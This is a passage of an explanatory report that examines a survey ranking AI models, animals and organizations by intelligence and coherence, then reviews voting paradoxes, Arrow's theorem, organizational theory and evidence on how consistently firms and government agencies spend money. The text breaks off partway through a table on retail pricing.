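The more intelligent organizations on the list are less coherent on average, although the two qualities are unrelated among organizations in general. If X is intelligence and Y is coherence, each has an average of 2/3 and a variance of 1/18 among the listed organizations. The average of X × Y is 5/12, so the covariance is 5/12 − (2/3)² = −1/36. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of −0.5.

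Statisticians call this collider bias. It arises when two variables, here intelligence and coherence, both affect whether something gets into the sample. A looser rule reduces the bias but does not remove it. If the two scores had to add up to only 0.5, seven out of eight organizations would be on the list, and the correlation would still be about −0.23.

The bias can also reverse a real relationship. Suppose intelligence and coherence follow bell curves and have a true correlation of 0.2, so that more intelligent organizations are slightly more coherent. If the list includes only organizations whose combined score on the two is above average, the correlation among them will be about −0.29.

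Nobody knows how strongly this affected the survey. The person who listed organizations had to make the list diverse but did not have to choose famous ones. Someone working from memory is still much more likely to name the US Congress or a large company than a badly run shop that closed after six months. The instructions did ask for well-known AI models. A model may become well known because it can do many things or because it does one thing reliably, and a model that did neither would probably remain unknown.

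Selection bias is a much less plausible explanation for animals and plants. People have heard of oak trees and ants because they are common, large or annoying, which has little to do with intelligence or coherence. Natural selection might remove a species that was both stupid and disorganized, but the trend would then hold among existing species, not only among those on the list. The trend was also strong among living creatures, where selection bias should be weakest, so this bias is unlikely to explain the whole result.

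One could test for the bias by drawing organizations at random from a register of companies and public bodies instead of relying on memory. Raters would know little about most of them, so they would need a file of evidence on each one, such as budgets and annual reports. This would take much longer but would give all the raters the same facts.

### Improving the survey

Sohl-Dickstein described his survey as a pilot based on the subjective judgments of a small group with similar backgrounds, and called the results suggestive rather than definitive. He wanted a later survey to use more raters from more varied fields, a larger and more systematic set of entities, and hypotheses and statistical tests registered in advance. He also suggested asking about other qualities, such as trustworthiness, benevolence and how much damage an entity could do.

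His most useful proposal is probably to change the definition of coherence and see whether the trend changes. For instance, one group of raters could judge how easily they can state an entity's aim in a sentence, and another how often the entity undoes its own work. If more intelligent entities did worse only on the first question, the original result would mostly reflect how simple their aims are. If they also did worse on the second, the result would be much better evidence for the hot mess theory.

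He would also replace sorting with paired comparisons, such as asking whether an ostrich or an ant is smarter. Sorting 60 entities takes a long time, and an entity's rank depends on what else is on the list. Adding ten apes would move everything below them down ten places. Ranks also don't show whether the gap between, say, 3rd and 4th place is tiny or enormous.

A researcher can use the paired answers to calculate Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Under the usual formula, the chance that a judge puts one entity above another is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the first entity's lead in points. About 76 per cent of judges would choose an entity with a 200-point lead. Each judge could compare as many or as few pairs as they liked, and a biologist could answer only the questions about animals. But Elo scores would not show whether the judges used the same definition. If half the judges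 chose the ostrich and half the ant, the two would get equal scores, whether everyone found the choice difficult or two camps used opposite definitions.

Sohl-Dickstein thought it would be even better to measure behaviour directly. Rough measures of intelligence already exist, such as IQ for people and brain size relative to body size for animals. For AI models, he suggested using the computation spent on training or the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). No such measure exists for coherence, and he thought finding one would be a major research contribution in itself.

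For an AI model, he suggested testing whether its performance holds up when the task or the random starting point of its training changes slightly. For living things and organizations, he proposed measuring how much of a scarce resource they spend on something other than their main purpose, which would be survival and reproduction for a living thing and its mission for an organization. The resource might be water or fixed nitrogen for a plant, time or food for an animal, and money or staff for an organization.

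A vaccination charity with a budget of $10 million a year might spend $6 million on vaccines and nurses, $2 million on fundraising, $1 million on offices and accounts, and $1 million on a museum of its own history. If only the museum counts as off-mission, the charity wastes 10 per cent of its money. The figure rises to 30 per cent if fundraising counts too, and to 40 per cent if offices and accounts also count. Sohl-Dickstein recognized this difficulty and asked how to classify fundraising, an animal's play, or its efforts to attract a mate. He hoped the relationship with intelligence would be strong enough to hold however these were classified.

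This would reasonably measure unity of goals if someone could state the goal fairly. It would work badly for people. The teacher's choir practice would count as incoherence unless singing helped her survive or have children, although she may never have wanted her whole life to serve those ends. The measure would also miss self-undermining behaviour. If one department of the charity booked appointments and another kept cancelling them, the charity might spend all its money on its mission and still vaccinate few people.

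Sohl-Dickstein also wondered whether institutions that have survived longer are more coherent than others of equal intelligence. Researchers could check this in historical records, but they would have to include institutions that failed, or they would again be studying only the ones people remember.

### From judgments to behaviour

Hägele and colleagues republished the survey in 2026 alongside their experiments on AI models. The questions, data and results were the same, so the republication adds no independent support. They gave the number of participants as 15, but that is the number of roles, not people.

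They also reversed the coherence ranks and called the result "error-incoherence", a term that elsewhere in their work means the share of an AI model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts. The survey's raters did not observe repeated attempts, and most of the entities had no correct answer to be measured against. When a critic said that a rock would count as extremely coherent, a member of the team replied that the measure is undefined for a rock until someone gives the rock an objective. The same is true of the oak tree, so a rater who put it near the top of the list had not estimated how its errors vary.

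The shared name makes the survey seem to confirm the experiments. The same team member later defended the claim about intelligence and incoherence by saying that two of three settings showed a robust relationship. One of those two was the survey. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* called it unserious to report the survey as a separate line of evidence. The criticism is fair if the question is how AI models behave. Anthropic described the survey more accurately in its summary of the research, which says smarter entities are "subjectively judged" to behave less coherently.

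The result is probably sound evidence of how scientists like these judge intelligence and coherence. The raters did not know the hypothesis, different people judged the two qualities, and the trend was clear in all three categories. When such scientists rank familiar entities by what they call coherence, the more intelligent ones rank lower on average. Individual scientists might still disagree, and they may not all have meant the same thing by coherence.

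The evidence about behaviour is much weaker, and its strength depends on what the raters could observe. They had little basis for judging whether an ant is more coherent than a tree. They had probably seen far more of the US Congress, whose members argue in public, block one another's bills and repeal their predecessors' laws. Congress ranked among the least coherent organizations.

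## How groups of consistent people can act inconsistently

The US Congress could replace one law with a second, the second with a third, and the third with the first, even if no member ever changed how they ranked the three. This is one of several ways an organization can be less coherent than its members. Some come from voting and make a group's choices or opinions inconsistent. Others come from how organizations divide up and pay for work, and mostly make their goals less unified or lead them to undermine themselves.

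### Majority cycles and the agenda

Suppose three town councillors have to decide what to build on an empty plot.

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Library | Park | Car park |
| Ben | Park | Car park | Library |
| Cara | Car park | Library | Park |

Each councillor's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a circle. Ann and Cara prefer the library to the park, Ann and Ben prefer the park to the car park, and Ben and Cara prefer the car park to the library. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this "paradox of voting" in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

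A contractor could exploit the council as the dean exploited the academic with three contracts. If the council plans to build a library, Ben and Cara will vote to pay a small fee to change the plan to a car park. Ann and Ben will then vote to pay another fee to change it to a park, and Ann and Cara will vote to pay a third to change it back to a library.

If the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the votes decides the result.

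| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library or park | Library | Library or car park | Car park |
| Park or car park | Park | Park or library | Library |
| Library or car park | Car park | Car park or park | Park |

The option the chair holds back until the end always wins, so a chair who knows the three rankings can choose the building without voting or lying.

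The councillors might anticipate this. If the first vote is between the library and the park, Ann can work out that the library would then lose to the car park, which she likes least. She can vote for the park instead, and the park then beats the car park. But even if all three councillors look ahead like this, the three orders still lead to three different buildings, so the chair can get the one they want by choosing a different order.

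Cycles need not be common. Three people can rank three options in 216 combinations, and only 12 of these produce a cycle, so a cycle would occur less than 6 per cent of the time if the rankings were random. Real opinions also tend to have some structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three bears who share a pot of porridge. Papa Bear likes it as hot as possible, Mama Bear as cold as possible, and Baby Bear likes it warm but would rather have it hot than cold. Each bear has a favourite temperature and likes the porridge less the further it is from that temperature. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have preferences like this along the same scale, majority voting always produces a ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top. In this example the middle voter is Baby Bear, so the bears will choose warm porridge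 whatever order they vote in.

The councillors' preferences about the plot don't lie along a line, though their preferences about how much to spend on a library probably would. There is some evidence that people's preferences come closer to lying along a line after they discuss an issue together.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one way to combine people's rankings into a group ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are at least three options, no rule for doing this can meet all five of the conditions in the table, though each seems modest. For each condition, the table also gives a rule that breaks it but meets the other four.

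| Condition | A rule that breaks only this condition |
|---|---|
| The rule works whatever rankings people have | Majority voting among an odd number of people, used only when their preferences lie along a line |
| The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle | Majority voting on every pair of options |
| If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group | Alphabetical order, whatever people want |
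| No one person's preferences always prevail | The chair's own ranking |
| The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two | Points for each place in a person's ranking |

Suppose five councillors vote by points, giving 2 to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their third. Three of them rank the library first, the park second and the car park third. The other two rank the park first, the car park second and the library third. The park wins with 7 points to the library's 6. If those two councillors now move the car park to last place, the library gets 8 points and wins, although nobody has changed their mind about whether the library is better than the park. The two may have originally ranked the library last only to help the park.

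Arrow proved that no rule meets his conditions for every possible set of rankings. This does not mean that a group will contradict itself on any particular occasion, so the political scientist William Riker went too far in thinking the theorem showed that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion. Arrow also considered only rules that use the order in which people rank the options. Such rules ignore information that groups often have, such as whether Ann slightly prefers the library or is desperate for it. Rules that let people grade each option can avoid the impossibility.

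The condition about one person prevailing is usually called non-dictatorship, but a dictator in Arrow's sense is only someone whose preferences the group always shares. The encyclopedia describes a man called Zelig who sits on a committee of three and always adopts the opinions of whoever is nearest. He is on the winning side of every majority vote, so he counts as a dictator even though he has no influence.

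Groups can also loosen the conditions slightly, but this may not help. The philosopher Allan Gibbard examined what happens if a group's strict preferences must not form a circle but its ties need not be consistent. Under the rules this allows, each member of some set can stop the group from preferring anything they oppose. A company in which five departments each have a veto would avoid circular preferences, but it might never get anything done.

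### Judges who agree with themselves but not as a court

Voting can also make a group's opinions inconsistent. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, in which three judges decide a contract case. Under the law, the defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it, and not otherwise.

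| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each judge's answers are consistent, a court that votes on each question will find that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable. This inconsistency is called the discursive dilemma. It resembles a majority cycle, but Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, pointed out that the usual theory of combining preferences cannot explain it, because the judges disagree about what is true rather than about what they want.

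List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. No rule for combining opinions can accept any consistent set of opinions from each member, treat all members alike and all questions alike, and also ensure that the group answers every question, never contradicts itself, and accepts whatever its answers imply.

In a court of three judges, two may think there was a contract, two that the defendant broke it, and two that these are not both true. Each claim has two votes, so a rule that treats all judges equally and all questions equally must accept all three claims or reject all three. The court contradicts itself either way, since rejecting all three means denying each of the first two claims while holding that both are true. The argument doesn't depend on the judges being human, so it would apply equally to a group of AI agents that voted.

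### How a group can become a consistent agent

The court could avoid the contradiction by voting only on the premises and deriving the conclusion from those votes. It would then find the defendant liable. List and Pettit considered this a workable way for a group to be rational, but it means the group sometimes has to ignore what most of its members think.

Another of their examples shows how serious this drawback can be. Three workers who own a company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device would work and they can afford to lose the money.

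| | Is the danger serious? | Would the device work? | Can they afford it? | Should they buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If they let the premises decide, they will buy the device, although all three of them oppose it.

People also have to agree on which questions are the premises. Someone who is sure that the defendant should not be liable might reason backwards and conclude that there was no breach. List and Pettit accepted that which questions count as premises depends on people's assumptions. So a chair who decides which questions the group votes on can have as much influence as one who decides the order of the votes.

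The same problem arises when a group makes decisions at different times. A political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. If it doesn't want to borrow, it has to cut other spending, but when those cuts come to a vote in September, a majority of members may oppose them. The party can then overrule the majority, reopen one of the earlier decisions, or have a programme it can't fund without borrowing.

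Groups can avoid inconsistency in other ways, but each has a drawback. They can let one person decide when the votes conflict, as many companies in effect let their directors do, but the members are then no longer equal. They can also require a larger majority. List and Pettit cite a proof that a group deciding three questions will never contradict itself by accepting both a claim and its denial if it accepts only answers that more than two thirds of its members support. Under this rule, the three judges would decide nothing, because only two of them agree on each question.

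In a later book, *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argued that groups with suitable procedures can be agents in their own right, with beliefs and aims that don't simply match those of their members. For example, a court that votes on premises would be consistent even if every judge were confused about what followed from them, because no one counts the judges' opinions on the conclusion. A group's consistency can therefore come from its procedures, and consistent members don't guarantee it and aren't always necessary.

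### The firm as a coalition

*A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by Richard Cyert and James March, describes a firm as a coalition of people, such as managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, who want different things from it. Most companies don't settle these disagreements by a vote. Augier (2009), in *Cyert, March, and the Carnegie School*, explains that Cyert, March and their colleague Herbert Simon thought standard economics took too little account of ordinary mistakes and the limits of people's knowledge and attention.

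Suppose a company makes chairs. Its sales department wants every model in stock, its factory wants to make one model for weeks at a time, and its finance department wants as little money as possible tied up in unsold chairs. Cyert and March thought that real firms rarely work out how much each of these is worth and find the best combination, as a firm with a single utility function would. Firms instead give each department its own target, such as delivering 95 per cent of orders within a week, keeping the cost of a chair below $80 or holding no more than $2 million of stock. A department that meets its target can stop worrying about it, so nobody has to decide how many late deliveries are worth a saving of $1 a chair.

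The targets may still conflict, and firms often deal with this by attending to one target at a time. After complaints about late deliveries, the chair company builds up its stock. Six months later the finance director notices how much this costs, and the company cuts its stock until customers complain again. An observer who recorded only stock levels would see the company reverse its choices without any change in prices or demand, even though each decision would make sense to the person who made it.

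Conflict also stays manageable because firms usually have more resources than they need, a surplus that Cyert and March called organizational slack. Suppose the chair company's workers would stay for $50 million a year in total and its shareholders for $10 million, but it has $75 million to share among them. The other $15 million may go to higher pay, comfortable offices and projects that only one manager likes. If the total falls to $62 million, the company can cut most of these extras without losing anyone. If it falls to $55 million, the company can't pay both groups enough to keep them, and the members have to confront disagreements they had been able to ignore.

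Spare resources could help explain why very successful organizations look disorganized. A rich firm can pay for two teams to build competing products, while a poor one has to choose between them. If this is right, success allows incoherence, and we shouldn't conclude that incoherence is a symptom of failure or that it makes organizations capable. It would still be unclear how much harm the conflicts do and whether settling them would be worth the effort.

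### The garbage-can model

The departments Cyert and March described have clear goals. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, considered organizations in which goals are vague and inconsistent, nobody fully understands how the work gets done, and people come and go from decisions. Their main example was the university, but they thought most organizations are like this some of the time.

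In the garbage can model, four things flow through an organization more or less independently: problems, solutions, people, and occasions for making a decision. A meeting about a new building is like a garbage can into which people throw whatever they have with them. One professor brings a complaint about parking, another brings a grievance about pay, and someone from the computing department brings a machine and hopes the university will find a use for it. The topics they discuss depend on who comes and what else is happening that week.

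Cohen and colleagues turned this into a computer simulation. Each run lasted 20 periods and had 10 decisions, 20 problems and 10 participants. In every period, each participant put energy into whichever decision open to them was closest to completion, and the program attached each unsolved problem to a decision by the same rule. The organization made a decision once the energy spent on it was enough to deal with all the problems then attached to it. The researchers simulated 324 situations by varying the difficulty of the problems, the rules about which participants and problems could be involved in which decisions, and how much energy important people had.

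The simulated organizations could make a decision by solving the problems attached to it, by acting quickly before any problems became attached, or by waiting until the problems moved to another decision. Cohen and colleagues called the second way oversight and the third flight. As an example of flight, a university committee may argue about a building for months because of parking and pay, then approve it in ten minutes once the people with those complaints have moved to a review of staff contracts.

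On average, the organizations made nine of their ten decisions but left 12.3 of the 20 problems unsolved. They had enough energy to solve all 20, and three times as much as they needed when the problems were easy. The table shows the share of decisions that solved at least one problem, depending on which problems could be attached to which decisions.

| Difficulty of problems | Any problem, any decision | Important problems have access to more decisions | Each problem has only one decision |
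|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 38% | 61% | 65% |
| Moderate | 4% | 27% | 60% |
| High | 35% | 23% | 50% |

Giving each problem its own place helped most, but problems then waited longer for a decision they could be attached to. Important decisions were less likely than unimportant ones to solve any problems. In organizations with a hierarchy, 86 per cent of the important decisions that came up early were made by oversight or flight, compared with 54 per cent of the unimportant ones.

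These percentages are less reliable than the general idea. Researchers who rebuilt the original program from its published code found that it had not correctly detected the three ways of deciding. Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *The garbage can model of organizational choice*, built a new version and found that some of the original results might result from particular modelling choices, but that the basic insights held under a wide range of conditions. Knudsen, Warglien and Yi, in *Garbage Can in the Lab*, gave real people a task based on the simulation. Most followed a strategy consistent with the model, though their behaviour varied more.

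The model also assumes much of the disorder it might seem to explain. The simulated participants have no goals of their own and go wherever a decision is nearly finished, so the simulation can't show that people with clear goals would produce the same result. It does show that an organization can be busy, have enough resources and finish most of what it starts while making little progress on its problems, just because of when things happen and who is present.

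### Public agencies and conflicting goals

Public agencies have a further difficulty because other people choose their goals. In *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, taken from his 1989 book on bureaucracy, the political scientist James Q. Wilson pointed out that legislatures, courts, politicians and interest groups all have some control over what an agency must do and how it may do it. Each may have a clear aim, but these aims can conflict. If a welfare department pays every claim within 24 hours, one senator will be pleased and another annoyed that some of the money went to people who weren't entitled to it. Wilson saw no objective way to decide how much accuracy to give up for speed.

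Lawmakers also give an agency goals that have nothing to do with its main work. Wilson's examples, quoted in a review of the book for FEE, an American free-market organization, include buying American goods, rehabilitating prisoners, employing disabled people and protecting the environment. An official buying desks may have to consider all of these. None of the goals is foolish, and each probably had majority support, but no one had to decide how they should fit together.

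An agency can also serve the public badly when it has few goals. Wilson's best-known example is an office of the Massachusetts Registry of Motor Vehicles, where people queued for 45 minutes or longer to get a driving licence. The Registry had lost about a quarter of its staff in 1981 while its work was increasing, and its clerks typed every form by hand. It offered essentially one service and did not seek to offer others. Its goals were fairly unified, but it lacked the money and freedom to pursue them well. Someone who judged it by the length of the queue might mistake a shortage of clerks for incoherence.

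### Rewarding one task at the expense of another

A government might try to improve the welfare department by paying its staff a bonus for each claim they process. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why this can make things worse. They studied workers who divide their effort between several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure.

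Suppose a caseworker will work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides them between processing claims and checking them. The department needs both, so suppose the value of her work is the hours she spends processing multiplied by the hours she spends checking. If she spends 20 hours on each, the value is 400. Her manager can count the claims she processes but can't tell how carefully she checks them. If he offers a bonus for each claim processed, she earns the most by spending all her time processing. Even if the bonus persuades her to work 50 hours, the value of her work is 50 × 0 = 0.

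A real caseworker would probably still check some claims out of conscience, so the loss would be smaller. But Holmström and Milgrom's general point holds whenever tasks compete for a person's time. The harder one task is to measure, the weaker an employer should make the reward for the others. This could explain why so many firms pay fixed wages even when they can measure part of the work well. Similarly, teachers paid for test scores may neglect curiosity and good writing, which the tests do not measure.

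The caseworker is entirely consistent, and she undermines the department's aim because she responds sensibly to its bonus. Holmström and Milgrom suggested that employers could give the easily measured tasks to workers with strong rewards and the rest to workers on fixed pay. The department might have one team process claims and another check them. But each team would then have its own target, like the departments of the chair company, and the processors would have no reason to care how many of their claims the checkers sent back.

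### What holds organizations together

Most organizations still do roughly what they exist to do, and the most obvious reason is hierarchy. If a chief executive can settle any dispute, a company can in principle be as consistent as its chief executive, because it no longer needs to give everyone's preferences equal weight. In practice one person cannot attend to everything. Krasner's *Are Bureaucracies Important?* describes political scientists who believed the American president could hardly control the permanent bureaucracy. Krasner thought they underestimated the president, who chooses the heads of departments and decides which of them to listen to. Both views could be true of the same president, who might control the few decisions he cares about and have little effect on thousands of others.

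Budgets make departments compare their projects in the same units. If another $100,000 of advertising would bring the chair company $300,000 and a new machine would bring it only $150,000, the company can see that advertising is the better use of the money. Comparisons like this make a company's choices more consistent when they are repeated across all its departments. Budget rules can also make choices less consistent. Wilson noted that most American federal agencies must return any money they have not spent by 30 September, so their managers have little reason to save.

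Profit gives a firm a common measure for very different activities. Wilson compared the Registry with a nearby McDonald's, where the queues were short and the staff polite. He argued that the difference had nothing to do with bureaucracy, since McDonald's had a 600-page manual specifying the thickness of its chips and the order in which to turn its burgers. But the restaurant's manager could estimate how much money shorter queues would bring in. A manager at the Registry who shortened the queues would earn nothing for the office and might attract people from the Boston office until the queues were as long as before.

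Competition punishes firms that fail to act on such estimates. Customers who dislike the service at McDonald's can go to Burger King, while drivers who dislike the service at the Registry have nowhere else to get their licences. But a firm only has to do as well as its rivals. If every chair company lets its sales and finance departments work against each other, none of them will lose customers because of it. A company with one brilliant product can also survive years of confusion in everything else, because competition acts on a firm's results. Researchers therefore have to measure how consistent real firms are.

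In an organization without profits or competitors, a clear mission that members believe in can still bring their preferences closer to a single line, like the bears' preferences about porridge, and make majority cycles less likely. If a vaccination charity promises to improve children's health, its staff can argue about whether to spend money on vaccines, clean water or school meals. If it promises to vaccinate as many children as possible, they have much less to argue about. But its nurses may then work only in the cities, where they can reach the most children in a day, and never visit the remote villages where the disease is spreading.

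## Evidence on the consistency of firms and public agencies

If coherence rises with capability, organizations should be more consistent than individuals, and the most capable organizations should be the most consistent. Economists have tested the first prediction by giving small groups the same choices as single people. To test the second, they have mostly had to rely on records of how firms and agencies use their money. These records show whether an organization gets as much as it could of something researchers assume it wants, such as profit or lives saved, but they are much weaker evidence of whether its goals are unified.

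### Pairs and teams in the laboratory

Bone, Hey and Suckling (1999), in *Are Groups More (or Less) Consistent Than Individuals?*, tested pairs of people for the certainty effect, in which people prefer a sure $3,000 to a likely $4,000 but choose the $4,000 when both are unlikely. Each pair had to agree on a choice, and these choices were inconsistent in almost the same way as those of individuals. With one exception, the researchers found no sign that taking part in a group made people's own choices more consistent.

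*Teams Take the Better Risks* (Kuon, Mathauschek and Sadrieh, 1999) reports an experiment from the University of Bonn in which teams complied with expected utility theory hardly any better than individuals did. Teams did do better by portfolio theory's standard of a high average return at a low risk.

Charness and Sutter (2012), in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, reviewed a wider range of experiments and judged groups more favourably. They concluded that groups more often choose as game theory predicts for self-interested players, while individuals are more likely to be influenced by biases and the limits of their reasoning. One such bias is the conjunction effect, as when people judge that someone is more likely to be a librarian who writes poetry than to be a librarian. Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin found that pairs made this mistake less often than single people,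 and groups of three less often still.

Some of the difference in the review is not due to mistakes. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other player refuses, neither gets anything. Gary Bornstein and Ilan Yaniv found that groups offered less than individuals did in this game. A person who offers a stranger half of $10 departs from the prediction for a selfish player, but may be generous and still consistent.

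The results for groups probably depend on whether one member can demonstrate the right answer to the others. Suppose 40 per cent of people can see that the librarian question has only one right answer, and that anyone who sees it can explain it to the rest of the group. A group of three will fail only if none of its members sees the answer, so it will succeed about 78 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6³).

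Nobody can prove which of two gambles another person should prefer, so the group has to compromise or vote, and voting can increase inconsistency. Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer the sure $3,000 in the first choice, and 65 per cent prefer the 20 per cent chance of $4,000 in the second. If random groups of three vote, about 90 per cent of the groups will choose the sure $3,000 and 72 per cent will choose the 20 per cent chance. Both majorities are larger than among individuals, so the groups will show the inconsistent pattern more strongly than their members.

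There is less evidence on GARP, the consistency condition for budget choices. *Collective Rationality*, an experiment registered for November and December 2025, uses the method of Choi and colleagues' budget experiments. Participants choose first alone and then in groups of three or five, and the researchers compare each group's Afriat index with those of individuals. The registration includes no results.

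Even a low score for a group would be hard to interpret. Suppose the shopper whose purchases of bread and milk scored 0.8 is really a couple, and one partner wants only bread and the other only milk. They spend $8 of their $10 on milk on the first day, when milk is expensive, and $8 on bread on the second, when bread is expensive, perhaps because they agree that whoever's food costs more should get more of the money. The couple waste nothing on either day, since neither partner could have had more without the other having less, but no single utility function that values both foods fits their purchases.

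Outside the laboratory, the economist Daniel Ferreira and a co-author studied bets on when the ice on the Tanana River in Alaska would break up. Betting pools' guesses varied less than individuals' guesses and were closer to the pattern of past dates. This might be only because extreme guesses cancel out. The average of four independent guesses has half the standard deviation of a single guess, even if nobody in the pool has any relevant knowledge.

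These groups are also very unlike companies. A few people who meet for an hour have no departments, budgets or chief executive, so they lack many of the causes of inconsistency in organizations and many of the remedies for it.

### The price of a year of life

Governments spend money on saving lives in many ways, so researchers can check whether they pay similar prices for similar results. Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, collected published estimates for 587 measures in the United States, including vaccinations, car safety and asbestos controls. They calculated what each measure cost per year of life saved.

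| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Control of toxic substances | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

Some measures saved more money than they cost, and others cost over $10 billion for each year of life saved. A buyer who cared only about money and years of life would set a maximum price per year, pay for every measure below it and refuse every measure above it.

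Tammy Tengs and John Graham tested how far the country was from doing this in *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996). They asked experts how widely each of the 185 measures with national figures was used. Tengs gave the results in a later report for the NCPA, an American think tank. The measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would have saved about 1.23 million years, roughly twice as many. That would have meant paying for every measure that cost less than about $600,000 per year of life saved, and no others.

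One of Tengs's examples shows how moving money between two programmes can save more years of life at no extra cost. Controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million for each year of life saved. Screening black newborns for sickle cell anaemia cost only $236 for each year, but a fifth of them were not getting it. At those rates, moving $45,000 from the first programme to the second would gain about 190 years of life and lose about three days.

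| Programme | Cost per year of life | Change in years of life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Phosphorus plants | $5,400,000 | 0.008 fewer (about three days) |
| Newborn screening | $236 | 191 more |

Moving an amount of money M from a programme that costs a for each year of life saved to one that costs b gains M/b − M/a years of life. The gain is positive whenever b is less than a, as long as the cheaper programme still has people to reach.

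Tengs and Graham estimate the total loss at 60,200 lives a year. Alternatively, the country could have saved as many lives as it already did for $31.1 billion less. This is more than the $21.4 billion it was spending, which is possible because some measures save more money than they cost.

### Which of the measures were real

The law professor Lisa Heinzerling disputed much of this in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002). She pointed out that 90 of the 185 measures were environmental, and that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had put only 11 of those into effect. Nobody had even proposed the most expensive measure in the earlier collection, a control on chloroform from paper mills that would cost $99 billion for each year of life saved. An agency with consistent spending priorities would decline to spend that much on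 a year of life.

This matters for the total because money nobody is spending cannot be moved to something better. Tengs said that she and Graham had assumed that only 20 of the 185 measures were completely unused, so they must have treated at least 59 of the unused environmental measures as partly in use. She replied that, according to the experts, firms might have adopted some of them voluntarily. Heinzerling thought this unlikely because firms rarely volunteer for expensive controls that mostly benefit other people, and she is probably right about the most expensive ones.

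Some of the enormous range in prices also came from disagreement among analysts. The collection listed arsenic controls at glass plants twice, at $2.3 million and $51 million for a year of life, because two analysts had made different estimates. An observer who took these for two programmes would wrongly conclude that the government paid very different prices for the same thing.

The comparison also depends on how future years of life are counted. Tengs and Graham reduced the value of each future year of life by 5 per cent for every year of delay, so a year of life 42 years from now counts for about an eighth of a year today. Controls on toxic substances mostly prevent cancers that would develop decades later, so this method makes them look far more expensive than measures that prevent deaths now. An official who valued present and future years of life equally would choose differently without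 being inconsistent.

Heinzerling's figures also show that most of the loss arose between thousands of doctors, companies and agencies with no common budget, and rarely within a single agency. More than half of the extra lives would have been saved by changes in medicine, such as doctors giving more advice about smoking, and less than 2 per cent by moving money within the EPA. The figures are therefore good evidence that the United States does not act like one agent with one aim, but weak evidence that its agencies contradict themselves.

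### Fairness, consent and the law

Agencies also have reasons to pay different prices for a year of life. Smokers have some choice about their risk, while people who live near a phosphorus plant may have none. A government might think it unfair to leave a few workers in great danger just because the same money could save more years of life elsewhere. Tengs and Graham counted only years of life, so any spending for these reasons counts as waste under their method.

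An agency may have no choice under the law. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, must protect employees from serious harm to their health as far as is feasible. Industry groups argued that OSHA therefore had to weigh costs against benefits. The Institute of Medicine's *Valuing Health for Regulatory Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (2006) recounts that the Supreme Court decided the law did not require this. If OSHA issues a very expensive rule under this law, any inconsistency may be between the laws Congress passed.

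This reply could excuse almost any decision, because an observer can always add another value to explain it. A fairer test is to compare measures that raise similar questions of fairness, consent and law. The Life You Can Save's *How Much Are We Willing to Spend to Save a Life* summarizes a list by John Morrall, a former official in the White House budget office, of 76 American regulations. OSHA's rules on respirators cost about $100,000 for each life saved, and its rules on formaldehyde cost more than $1 billion. Both protect workers from harmful substances at work, so differences in consent or legal duty can hardly explain a gap this large. The formaldehyde rules may also prevent nonfatal illnesses, but those benefits would have to be enormous to explain the gap.

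When agencies did weigh costs against benefits, they also used very different values for a human life. *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, found some agreement on $1 million to $2 million. But staff at the EPA alone had used figures from $400,000 to $7 million. Analysts sometimes try several values to see whether their conclusion changes. But if they pick a different value for each regulation, the agency could approve one rule and reject another that saves more lives for less money.

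None of this shows that agencies are less consistent than people. Someone may pay extra for organic vegetables but put off buying a $10 smoke alarm. Nobody has listed one person's safety decisions and calculated the cost per year of life saved for each, and a fair comparison would need such a list for many people.

### The same prices in different shops

Profit is a more plausible single aim for a company than years of life are for a government. *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2017) examined whether American shops set the most profitable prices. The study used sales records from 2006 to 2014 for 73 chains, and its main analysis covered 1,365 products in 9,415 food stores.

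Shops in the same chain can have customers with very different incomes. In the average chain, income per head ranged from $23,100 at shops near the bottom to $41,600 at shops near the top. Poorer customers tend to respond more strongly to prices. If η is the percentage change in the quantity a shop sells when its price rises by 1 per cent, the most profitable price is the product's cost multiplied by η/(1 + η).

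| Shop | η | Best price for a product that costs the shop $1 |
|---|---|---|
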